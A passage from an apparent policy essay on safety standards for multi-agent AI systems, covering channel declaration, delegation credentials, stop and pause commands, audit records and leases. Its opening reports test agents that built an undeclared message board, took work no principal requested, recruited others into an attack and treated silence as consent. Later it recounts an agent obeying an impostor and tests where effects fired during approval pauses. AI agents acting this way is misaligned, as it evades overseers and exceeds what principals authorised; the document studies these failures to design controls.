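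Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had impossible tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A protocol that accepted "not possible" as a valid report would have allowed those agents to stop, though their training might still have led them to keep trying.

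The agent that had started the board handed its research to a new agent with a much larger budget, and the new agent became an orchestrator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this orchestrator. The orchestrator also assigned recruiters to persuade agents near the end of their budgets to risk failing their own tasks for the group. These delegation chains looked much like those of an ordinary project, except that no principal had asked for the work. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

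The agents developed rules for shared resources that included owners and messages such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. When one owner had stopped responding and its file had disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from a backup. The owner thanked it on returning. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes to a riskier proposal before going ahead. A standard could set a minimum time for responses and forbid agents from treating silence as consent to an action.

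Names on the board were also unreliable. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR found 429 signed messages by 13 July, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The board also adds to the lesson from FIPA, because the agents using it worked out message types, mailboxes and signatures in a little over four days without a standards body. They often understood messages that seemed to lack necessary context, which METR suggests may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A travel agent and a hotel agent built on different companies' models might understand each other less well, so this is not strong evidence that agents can do without a common standard.

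OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents had used shared storage to leave each other notes. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

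### Requirements for channels and group size

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, with which a model can start a small number of helper agents. The company believes that the habit of improvising other channels grew out of this training. Providing an official channel is therefore not enough, and a standard also has to cover the unofficial ones. The July incident suggests these requirements:

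- The operator declares every channel between agents, with its purpose, its members and the person responsible. A channel is any place where one agent can leave information for another, including shared storage.
- Every message has a verifiable sender, and the overseer can read the log and close the channel.
- An agent accepts work from another agent only under a task contract that leads back to a principal. The credentials that prove this are a separate matter.
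- If agents use an undeclared channel, the operator pauses them and informs a named overseer, who decides whether they may continue.
- Each task and each channel has a maximum number of agents.

The third requirement would have ruled out the orchestrator's assignments, and under the fourth, the 27 June decision would not have been the on-call staff's to make.

A per-task limit on the number of agents can work as a budget. Suppose the traveller's request allows eight agents. The travel agent counts as one, gives a budget of three to the hotel agent and two to the flight agent, and keeps two in reserve. The hotel agent counts towards its own three, so it can bring in two more. Nobody needs to see the whole delegation chain to keep the total at eight or below. However, the 1,200 July agents were working on separate tasks, so a per-task limit would have counted each one separately. Only a limit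 on the channel would have applied to their total.

Neither report on the incident gives a safe maximum number of agents, and any number would be a judgement. An alarm set at ten agents would have gone off on the first evening, but that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight.

A declaration also doesn't stop agents from hiding messages elsewhere, such as in the notes field of a hotel booking, so operators have to separate shared services and monitor them. This is easier when one operator controls all the agents, which *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) calls a closed system. OpenAI could recover the board's contents because it ran the service that held them, whereas each company involved in the Vienna trip can monitor only its own systems.

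### What the restrictions would cost

One objection is that restricting communication also blocks useful cooperation. OpenAI itself says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem and that its models need it to work quickly. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, which together produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

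Most of this cooperation could continue over declared channels, since the operator registers a channel once and nobody has to approve each message. The limits on group size would restrict cooperation more. Suppose snow closes Vienna airport and the agents of 300 stranded travellers all need to find rooms. Fewer of them would chase the same room if they could all share news of vacancies, but a limit of eight agents per group would prevent that. The overseer should be able to raise the limit, and the standard should require a record of who raised it and for how long. Agents from companies with no prior arrangement would still be unable to help each other spontaneously, and a drafter should accept that as a real drawback.

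Hotel agents could also use a vacancy channel to coordinate their prices, so someone outside the group should be able to read its log. Setting strict limits only for agents that can cause effects, and looser ones for agents that can only exchange information, could be a mistake. OpenAI had intended its July agents to have no access to outside systems, so they would have had the looser limits under that rule.

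## Specifying who an agent acts for and who may stop it

If agents accept only work that traces back to a principal, the hotel agent needs a way to check where a request came from. When the travel agent asks for a room in Vienna, the hotel company must establish four things: which agent is calling (identity), whether the caller really is that agent (authentication), what the agent may do (authorisation), and whose authority it is using and whether that person passed it on (delegation).

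Authenticating a user doesn't establish whether an agent is acting for them or what it is allowed to do. If a traveller gives an AI travel agent their airline password, the airline authenticates the traveller but doesn't learn that an agent is acting, or that the traveller set it a spending limit. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of sharing as common and says it leaves gaps in accountability. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

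### The fields of a credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials, which are signed digital statements that another program can check. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second describes the agent and builds on identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 for individual running instances of AI systems. The third, a delegation token signed by the user, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. It can also include a summary of the goal and addresses for revocation and audit logs.

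A standard credential for the trip could contain these fields.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Travel agent, instance 4471 | Separates this agent from other copies |
| Operator | The travel company's registered name | Shows who runs the agent and answers for it |
| Principal | The traveller, on the employer's account | Shows whose authority the agent uses |
| Purpose | Business trip to Vienna, 9 to 12 November | Helps people judge whether an action fits |
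| Limits | One return flight and one room, €1,000 in total | Tells services what to refuse |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | Ends the permission if nobody withdraws it |
| Stop contact | An address that accepts stop orders at any hour | Reaches someone who can halt the agent |

The stop contact goes beyond what South and colleagues propose. A revocation address lets someone withdraw the credential, but the agent may keep working on anything that doesn't require it.

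Records must still identify an agent's operator after the agent's credential expires. At the IETF meeting in Vienna, one participant pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is only useful if someone can later identify who was responsible for the agent. Another wanted to separate the token that links an action to a mission from the token that authorises the action. The purpose field should therefore not grant any permissions. Otherwise, an agent could justify a €300 dinner as part of a business trip.

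Limits on what an agent may do need fixed fields, just as prices and dates do in messages between agents. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's plain-language permission into structured rules, which the user then checks. For example, the model might turn "somewhere central" into a list of four districts.

Restrictions can still be lost before they reach the service that has to apply them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, while the credential specifies only "send mail". The mail service then validates the credential correctly and lets the agent write to anyone. The paper's test is that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the user's policy also allows. A payment credential that specifies only "up to €600" would fail this test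 if the user had asked for a refundable room.

### Dividing €1,000 between two agents

Suppose the traveller allows €1,000 for the whole trip. A grant here is the signed permission that passes from one party to the next.

1. The traveller logs in with an identity provider, registers the travel agent and signs grant U, for one flight and one room costing up to €1,000 together.
2. The travel agent signs two narrower grants that refer to U. Grant F lets the flight agent spend €400 on the flight, and grant H lets the hotel agent spend €600 on the room.
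3. The flight agent asks the payment company to charge €380 and presents F and U. The payment company checks the signatures, checks that F is no wider than U and that nobody has withdrawn either, and makes the charge.
4. The traveller withdraws H. The payment company now refuses new charges from the hotel agent. Grant F depends on U but not on H, so the flight stays booked.

Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. If the hotel agent changes €600 to €900, the signature no longer matches. If it signs a €700 grant for a fourth company's agent, the payment company can see that the grant exceeds H. Zhou and Zhang describe two recent designs of this kind. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls, and CAPMAS uses macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but not remove any.

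Making each grant no wider than U is not enough to limit total spending. Two grants of €1,000 would each meet that rule, yet together they would allow €2,000. The grants must also satisfy F + H ≤ €1,000, which a payment company that sees only H can't check. Even if H is set correctly, it could be used to pay for two €600 rooms if nobody recorded the first payment.

Reserving money before booking, which prevents race conditions, also helps here. In Zhou and Zhang's version, a shared record holds the reservations, and checking the balance and reserving the money are a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last €100. If one payment company handles both bookings, it can keep the record. Otherwise the standard has to specify who keeps it, and the company that issued the traveller's card is a reasonable choice.

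### Withdrawing one branch

Separate branches of a delegation can also lead to the same agent. Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent use the same currency agent, and the hotel agent has passed the room search to a fourth company. Withdrawing the hotel agent's authority should end the room search but leave the currency agent available to the flight agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result with a graph *G*, in which each arrow is a delegation. For a withdrawn arrow *e*, the agents that lose authority are

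*T(e, G)* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where "reach" means every agent that some path connects to the original principal, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. Before the withdrawal, paths from the traveller reach the travel, flight, hotel, currency and room-search agents. Without the arrow from the travel agent to the hotel agent, they reach only the travel, flight and currency agents. The hotel and room-search agents therefore lose their authority.

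Simpler methods cancel too much or too little. Cancelling everything below the hotel agent also cuts off the currency agent, while cancelling only the agents that one company deployed misses the fourth company. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals and found that methods based on trees or on single agents could not express the right result. A standard should apply their rule to each grant as well as each agent, because the currency agent should still refuse a request that arrives under H.

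Revocation, like cancellation, cannot recall a charge that the hotel agent has already submitted. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the charge's outcome as unknown and keeping the €600 reserved until the service confirms what happened. Releasing the money at once could let the travel agent spend it twice, and holding it forever would block useful work, so someone has to ask the payment company whether the charge went through. If an agent gets no reply and tries a different hotel, an operation number, such as the booking number in a repeated MCP call, doesn't help because the new request won't carry it.

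### Where OAuth and workload identity fall short

OAuth lets one program use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. For example, a calendar can use it to read an itinerary from an airline. MCP already uses OAuth. Workload identity gives running programs their own credentials, and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an emerging standard for this. A workload credential can prove that the caller is the hotel company's software, but not that the traveller asked for a room.

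An OAuth token can show that the traveller gave permission, but often only in broad terms such as "make payments". According to NIST, anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can present it. OAuth extensions partly address these problems. Rich Authorization Requests allow detailed permissions, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token harder to use, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of a permission through a chain of calls so that the permission can be narrowed along the way.

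Even with these extensions, the drafter must still settle the running total, the lasting owner and revocation across companies. One participant at the Vienna meeting said that OAuth had been found not to fit agents, but the draft minutes record no reasons, so the remark is weak evidence for replacing it. Another noted that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer available. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for that meeting, calls for tokens bound to the specific operations an agent may perform for a user, and leaves changes to existing protocols to the groups that maintain them. A safety standard could do the same by stating which OAuth and WIMSE options to use and adding only the missing records.

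### What NIST asked

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took up these questions in February 2026 as part of a wider NIST initiative on agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity needs to include and whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to limit its access when nobody can predict what it will need, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof and achieve non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot later deny what it did.

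None of the questions is about who may stop an agent; the closest is about revoking an agent's keys. The project starts with agents inside a single enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Its first results may therefore not cover a travel agent that deals with an unfamiliar hotel agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. The blog post draws on them and warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means "super intelligence"), reports that the centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. A draft project description is still to come, so a drafter can use the paper as a list of questions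 but not yet as guidance.

### Who may interrupt

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button is only one part of a stop, and that the law also has to settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts.

Perez also explains why control should be outside the model. A model's output has no effect until a program with access to accounts carries it out, and people can revoke that program's access whatever the model produces. Perez cites Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) on these programs.

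No company controls the whole trip, so several parties need stop powers. The table gives one possible allocation.

| Who | What they may stop | Ground | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Anything under the user's own grant | None needed | Proof that the order comes from the user or a named overseer |
| Deployer, such as the hotel company | Its own agent | A fault, a breach of policy or suspected misuse | Immediate notice to the principal |
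| Platform, such as the payment company | Its service to the agent | Signs of fraud or attack | One credential first, the whole account only if that fails |
| Affected third party, such as a hotel flooded with unpaid holds | Nothing directly; it may request a pause | Evidence of present harm | A deadline for the operator to answer |
| State | What the law permits | A legal power named in the order | Review by a court or another independent body |

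The third party's right to an answer resembles a rule California adopted after a 2012 refinery fire. It lets any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The person who notices a hazard often does not know how to stop a plant safely, so they must be able to reach someone who does.

Governments' powers to stop dangerous operations vary in strength. Under US workplace safety law, an inspector who finds imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. European law on major industrial hazards requires governments to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient. A standard for agents should support such orders without trying to define when they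 are lawful.

An order can also stop far more than its author intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the evidence but trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited, and full access returned on 1 July. A drafter can't prevent such disputes, but can require every stop order to state its scope, its grounds and the conditions for lifting it.

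### Triggers, sequence and liability

A single alarming action is easy to specify as a trigger for a pause, but Perez points out that harm can also build up through small steps that each look sensible. In a 2026 study that Perez cites, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. A standard could therefore allow a pause in response to a pattern, such as three rooms held for one traveller, even if each hold was within the limits.

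The sequence matters because withdrawing an agent's authority can also leave it unable to clean up. If the traveller cancels every permission at once while the hotel agent is holding a room, the agent can no longer release it. Perez draws a similar lesson from chemical plants, where cutting the power can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Each grant should therefore separate permission to make new bookings and payments from permission to release holds and send reports. A stop order ends the first immediately and the second after a short, fixed time.

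Someone may also order a stop without good reason, and the traveller may lose a cheap room as a result. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume, and the AI rules do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop. London's railway byelaws, by contrast, set a fine for using an emergency system without reasonable cause.

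The task contract can assign liability, which is beyond the scope of a technical standard. It could protect anyone who orders a pause in good faith on a listed ground, and let the other parties recover their costs from anyone who orders one in bad faith or on an unlisted ground. The standard should require agents to obey a valid pause first and let people contest it afterwards, with a deadline for a decision.

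Making people liable may make them hesitate to stop an agent. Near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. Perez analyzed 1,213 AI incidents, coded by two language models, and found no stop in about 80% of them. This suggests that missing stops are a serious problem, but a database of harmful incidents will include few needless stops that only wasted money.

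### Conflicting orders and false ones

Suppose the employer pays for the room and orders the hotel agent to stop, while the traveller orders it to carry on. Under a simple rule, either can stop the agent, but only the person who stopped it, or someone ranked higher in the grant, can let it resume. This rule favours stopping because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unwanted payment.

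A pause could leave the traveller in Vienna at midnight with no bed, so the rule should block new effects without undoing old ones. Cancelling a paid room is also a new effect, and the grant should name who may order it. If a hold will lapse during the pause, the employer's travel manager needs to decide what to do about it before then.

Under the rule in *VERA*, any one path of authority is enough. If the employer and the traveller had each authorised the hotel agent, it would remain authorised after the employer withdrew. That is reasonable for searching but not for charging the employer's card. Each grant should therefore specify whether it is sufficient alone or also needs another party's grant.

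Impostors can also misuse the power to stop an agent. Perez recounts a case from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A rival hotel seller could use the same trick to halt bookings. Agents should check the signature on a stop order and the issuer's right to give it, and the power to stop an agent should never include the power to delete records or transfer control.

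Strict identity checks may block someone who needs to stop an agent. Perez imagines an agent letting an oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Where there is physical danger, a standard should require a stop control that anyone present can use, and accept some false alarms. A hotel booking poses no such danger, so checking who gave the order is worth the delay.

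### Identifiers that follow people

A permanent agent identifier makes investigations easier but also lets hotels and airlines combine their records of one traveller's journeys. A central identity provider could log each place where the agent presents its credential. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which let an agent disclose only the facts a service needs. A hotel's agent, for example, might learn that an employer has authorised €600 without learning which employer. OAuth-based systems already have well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens, though, and verifiable credentials would need more work to match them at scale.

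A drafter can also separate the two needs. The operator's identifier can be permanent, while the agent and the traveller get new ones for each trip. The travel company keeps the key that connects them and discloses it only for a dispute, a safety investigation or a lawful demand. Critics could object that this makes the travel company a target for thieves and lets it obstruct an inquiry. Keeping a sealed copy of the key with an independent party would reduce the risk of obstruction, but would give thieves a second place to steal the key from.

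### The action record

An investigator who asks why the hotel charged €600 after a cancellation needs more than a list of messages. For each attempted effect, the record should hold:

- the time, the agent and its operator
- the grant and its version, with the chain back to the principal
- an operation number that stays the same across retries
- the exact action, such as the amount, the payee and the tool
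- its status: reserved, submitted, completed, failed or unknown
- any human approval, with the wording the person saw
- any stop order, with its issuer, ground and time of arrival, and what the agent did next

MCP's trace identifiers can help match entries from different companies. Booth and colleagues also want agents to log their intent. An agent's account of its reasons may be wrong or misleading, so the record should label it as the agent's own statement.

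Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, to make tampering with the record detectable. If someone alters an old entry, its code changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The hotel company could still rewrite the whole record and recompute every code, so it should regularly send the latest code to an outside party. The agent should also have no control over the software that writes the record, which could run, for example, in the gateway between the hotel agent and the payment tool.

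None of this shows whether the hotel company failed to record something. An investigator can find missing entries by comparing the hotel company's record with the payment company's, where a charge should appear under the same operation number. Both companies therefore have to keep their records for at least as long as the traveller can dispute the charge. They can store names and card details separately, so that deleting the personal data later doesn't break the chain of codes.

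## Specifying stop, pause and resume across many agents

A grant can show that the travel manager may stop the hotel agent, but every company on the trip must also agree on what "stop" means. One developer might have the agent finish the current booking first, while another might have it drop the booking halfway or refund it. A standard should therefore define several commands and, for each one, a condition that is true once the receiving company confirms the command.

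| Command | Use on the trip | What must be true on confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slow an agent that is holding too many rooms | The agent and all agents working under it together stay below a stated number of effects per minute |
| Pause | Wait while the traveller checks the dates | No new effect starts, the task keeps its state, and the reply lists any room hold that will lapse |
| Cancel one branch | Drop the hotel but keep the flight | No new effect starts under the hotel task or any part of it that another agent took on; the reply lists effects already made |
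| Stop all | Call off the whole trip | The same for every branch, including queued and scheduled work |
| Revoke | Withdraw the hotel agent's permission to pay | Payment services refuse new requests that depend on that permission |
| Resume | Continue after a pause | No other pause covers the work, and no completed effect happens again |
| Undo | Get the money back | The company reports a result for each effect: reversed, failed or impossible |

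A throttle has to cover the whole group, because an agent limited to one booking a minute could otherwise hand work to five others. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic throttles as part of a circuit-breaker system. A sudden rise in transactions between agents might first trigger rate limits or higher fees for the fastest agents, and in a serious case a pause of all non-essential activity. Analysts then classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumes. The proposal is for a controlled market of agents that doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows what thresholds would work.

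A2A and MCP support cancellation but not pause or resume. Two Internet-Drafts, both written by individuals and without IETF endorsement, go further. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) includes SUSPEND among its twelve methods, but using it would mean replacing HTTP with a new protocol for agent traffic, which is a lot to adopt for one command. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) sets rules for suspending agents inside an organisation, but its eight lifecycle states do not include a suspended one. Version 00 of Larsson's draft expired on 5 October 2026, and version 06 of Hood's has an expiry date of 29 October.

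### Receipt and confirmation

The company that receives a stop order should reply twice, first to acknowledge the order and then to report whether the condition in the table holds. Treating the acknowledgment as that report is risky, because a charge can still go through after a successful cancellation. Even further evidence may not show whether the condition holds. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the controller also revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit, yet a request already waiting in another company's queue can still take effect.

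Asking each company whether it has any work left doesn't solve this either. The hotel company can check its outgoing queue just before it sends a request, and the payment company can check its incoming queue just before the request arrives. Both then truthfully report that they have no work left.

Zhu and Wang's remedy has three parts. First, each permission carries a version number, and a stop retires the current one. Second, every service that can cause an effect installs a fence, a rule to refuse new work under the retired number. Third, the companies account for each hand-over between them, to establish what happened to every request one sent to the other. A standard could call the three possible findings *stopped*, *still running* and *unknown*. If evidence is missing, the finding is always *unknown*, and waiting longer never changes it to *stopped*. On the trip, the travel agent would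 tell the user that it had asked to cancel the hotel but couldn't yet rule out a charge.

A2A's opacity only partly limits this. Zhu and Wang prove that an outsider can't confirm a stop at a company that offers no way to query its work, no fence, no expiry and no final receipt. From outside, a company with nothing left to do looks the same as one with a delayed charge. The hotel company can keep its agent's plans private, but it has to provide at least one of these four mechanisms for an outsider to confirm a stop.

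The proofs assume that the companies have registered every service and message route that matters. Zhu and Wang tested the design on a small suite that used no real outside services. In three runs without a fence, an effect already scheduled went through after the stop, while in four runs with a fence, the fence blocked it. These results support the logic of the design, but they are weak evidence that banks and hotels could run it together.

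### Four clauses for a stop

The conditions also have to hold inside each company's software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a July preprint by a single independent researcher, sets out what people reasonably expect when an agent waits for approval, or when they cancel its run (one execution of a task):

1. **Approval:** no effect that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision.
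2. **Rejection:** a rejected effect never happens.
3. **Resumption:** each effect happens at most once, even if the program repeats a step.
4. **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further effect of that run occurs.

Khan counts an effect as happening at the moment the tool can no longer reverse it on its own, such as when it sends the request that collects a payment. A tester can therefore use a log to answer yes or no for each clause, which makes the clauses easy to adopt in a standard.

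An agent that never did anything would satisfy all four, so a standard also needs deadlines for decisions. Khan tried a separate program that rejected any request still waiting after half a second, and the rejection held even when a valid approval arrived later. For a hotel booking, the deadline might be ten minutes.

The word "run" also needs to be defined carefully. Each of Khan's tests took place inside a single framework, a library that developers use to build agents. But on the trip, the clauses would have to cover everything under the hotel task, including the work of the fourth company's agent.

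### Tests on six frameworks

Khan tested the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first tests used no AI model because they were testing only the frameworks. For each clause, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break it, and had the tool add a line to a log when the effect occurred.

All five frameworks with an approval gate broke the first clause. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test. The fault appears when an agent does two things in parallel. The hotel agent might ask the traveller to approve the booking and charge the card in the same step. The framework pauses the part that asked, but the other part still charges the card. If the traveller then says no, the rejection comes too late to stop the charge, which breaks the second clause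 as well.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find when the fault occurs. All 577 effects scheduled in parallel with the approval request and in the same step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps or the 363 effects that depended on the approval did. Until frameworks change, developers can avoid the fault in LangGraph by never scheduling an effect in the same step as an approval request.

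The fault is hard to remove without introducing another drawback. If several branches can cause effects in parallel, and an approval request pauses only its own branch, a framework must do one of three things. It can make the other branches wait, which is slower, let them continue, which leaves the fault in place, or send every effect to a checkpoint that checks whether a pause is in effect.

Results on the third clause varied. Both versions of LangGraph restart a paused step from its beginning, so a payment that came before the approval request was made twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit keep a record of completed work, so they made the payment only once.

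All six frameworks broke the fourth clause in at least one set-up, usually because a tool running on a separate thread carried on after the cancellation. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls built into agent frameworks, similarly finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the cooperation of the running code, and that only killing a process forces it to stop. In Microsoft's older Semantic Kernel, for instance, agents that have already received their messages continue after someone cancels the group's work.

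Timeouts showed that better behaviour is possible. OpenAI's kit doesn't let developers attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem while building the agent. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the effect still happened. A standard could require products to follow OpenAI's approach and reject any setting that would prevent them from stopping as promised.

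### How often the fault appears

Khan then connected four AI models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks likely to trigger the fault. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an effect happened while the approval was pending.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

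The fault occurred every time a model requested the risky action together with another one, because Khan's program put the approval on one branch and the effect on a parallel one. It is more useful to know how often models combine actions this way, which depends heavily on the task.

The fault stayed latent on τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude usually looked up information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In 71 turns that included an action needing approval, neither model combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more such actions together in 9 of its 52 turns, but Claude never did. But on five tasks that Khan wrote to need two effects, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both effects at once in all 500 runs.

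A trip has several effects, so it is closer to the second group. About 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks in τ-bench also need at least two changes to the customer's records. But neither these tasks nor Khan's own give a rate for commercial use. Khan found 13 relevant reports on three public issue trackers. Most were about repeated or uncancelled work, and none described an effect that happened while someone was deciding.

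The paper is a preprint, but its test code is available. Framework makers may have fixed some faults since, and newer models may combine actions more or less often than these four. The framework tests are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that rules on every effect. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the run's ID, a key for the effect and a note of whether the effect needs approval. The gate then checks in this order:

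1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect and the tool acts.

The framework can still run its branches in the wrong order, but a charge that reaches the gate early waits there. Searches don't pass through the gate, so the hotel agent can keep comparing rooms during a pause. The key serves the same purpose as the operation number in the action record, so it must not change when the framework restarts a step.

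When Khan sent the effects in the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none happened during a pause. In 20 τ-bench conversations, which typically lasted 37 seconds, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and took a median of 1.1 milliseconds for each. The gate ran on the same machine in that test. When Khan ran three copies of the gate for reliability and simulated a 10-millisecond network delay, each decision took about 21 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a hotel booking.

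All of this works only if every effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the payment tool, the charge still goes out. Operating-system controls can reduce this risk by letting tools reach only the gate over the network, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Khan demonstrated this on Linux and used further controls for effects that travel through shared files or memory. Like an MCP gateway, a gate covers only its own company's traffic, so each company that can cause an effect needs one.

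The gate also blocks everything when it breaks down, because tools don't act without its permission. This is the right default for payments, but it makes the hotel company's business depend on the gate working.

### Passing a stop down the tree

A stop order for the hotel has to reach the hotel agent, the currency agent's work for it and the fourth company's room search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sub-agents can otherwise continue unseen after someone terminates their supervising agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop a single action or an agent's whole run, combined with reliable tracking of all the work an agent has started or delegated. They also suggest letting some automated monitors stop agents, since monitors can react faster than people.

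A standard could require each company that receives a stop order to do the following:

1. Block new effects and new delegation under the task.
2. Forward the order to every agent that holds part of the task.
3. Collect their replies.
4. Report *stopped* only if its own work and all the work below it have stopped.

An agent that receives a stop or pause order must stop delegating work before it forwards the order. Otherwise, a hotel agent, for example, could forward the order and then hand its search to a new agent that never receives it. Each order also needs its own ID, so that an agent that receives it by two routes handles it only once.

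Software outside the agent's control should carry out these steps, using a register of delegated work, because the agent might have crashed. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of controller for AI tests. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access, and keeps records that the agents can't alter. The paper also warns that stopping an agent can start new work. If the hotel company has a backup that takes over whenever its agent stops sending a regular signal, the controller has to disable the backup before stopping the agent.

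Revoking an agent's credentials can work even when nobody can contact the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, so that revocation doesn't depend on their cooperation. This is a strong backup to forwarding, though like any revocation it can't recall a request that a service has already accepted. Under the same proposal, revocation takes effect only after any notice period in the parties' contract. That delay may be fair when one company ends a business relationship, but an emergency stop can't wait, so the standard should allow an immediate pause during the notice period.

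### Leases and the cost of delay

Forwarding takes time, and the agents keep working until the order arrives. For example, 12 agents might form a tree three hand-overs deep, with each agent checking for orders every 30 seconds and needing up to 2 seconds to process and forward one. The last agents could then receive the order up to 3 × 32 = 96 seconds after it was sent. If each agent takes five actions a minute, the group takes one a second, so up to 96 actions could follow the order.

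This is an upper limit, because agents near the top stop sooner. With two agents at the first level, four at the second and six at the third, the total is about 75.

A lease is permission to act that lapses unless renewed at short intervals. Computer scientists have used leases since at least 1989, originally to keep copies of files consistent across machines. For the trip, a lease service would renew each agent's lease, and every tool would check the lease before acting. To stop the group, the overseer orders the service to stop renewing leases. If each lease lasts 20 seconds, all of them lapse within 20 seconds of the order, so at most 20 further actions follow instead of 96, even if no agent receives the order.

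The figure of 20 depends on several assumptions:

- Every tool checks the lease for every action. One that doesn't will keep accepting requests.
- The lease service receives the stop order at once. If the order takes 32 seconds to get there, the limit is 52 actions.
- The clocks agree. If the tools' clocks run a second behind, one more action is possible.
- Tools act immediately. A charge that enters a queue in the nineteenth second could go out an hour later, so the payment company needs to check the lease again when it sends the charge.
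- No agent can extend its authority by issuing leases of its own. If each level gave the next a fresh 20-second lease, the last could lapse after 60 seconds. A lease should never outlast the one it comes from.

Leases also cause false stops, because an agent has to stop if a network fault prevents renewal. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 fails at random. If the 12 agents each renew once, just before the lease ends, they make 2,160 renewals an hour and about two of them fail. If they renew every 10 seconds instead, a lease lapses only after two failures in a row, which happens about once every ten days. However, leases then have more time left when a stop order comes, so about 15 further actions follow on average instead of 10, though the maximum remains 20.

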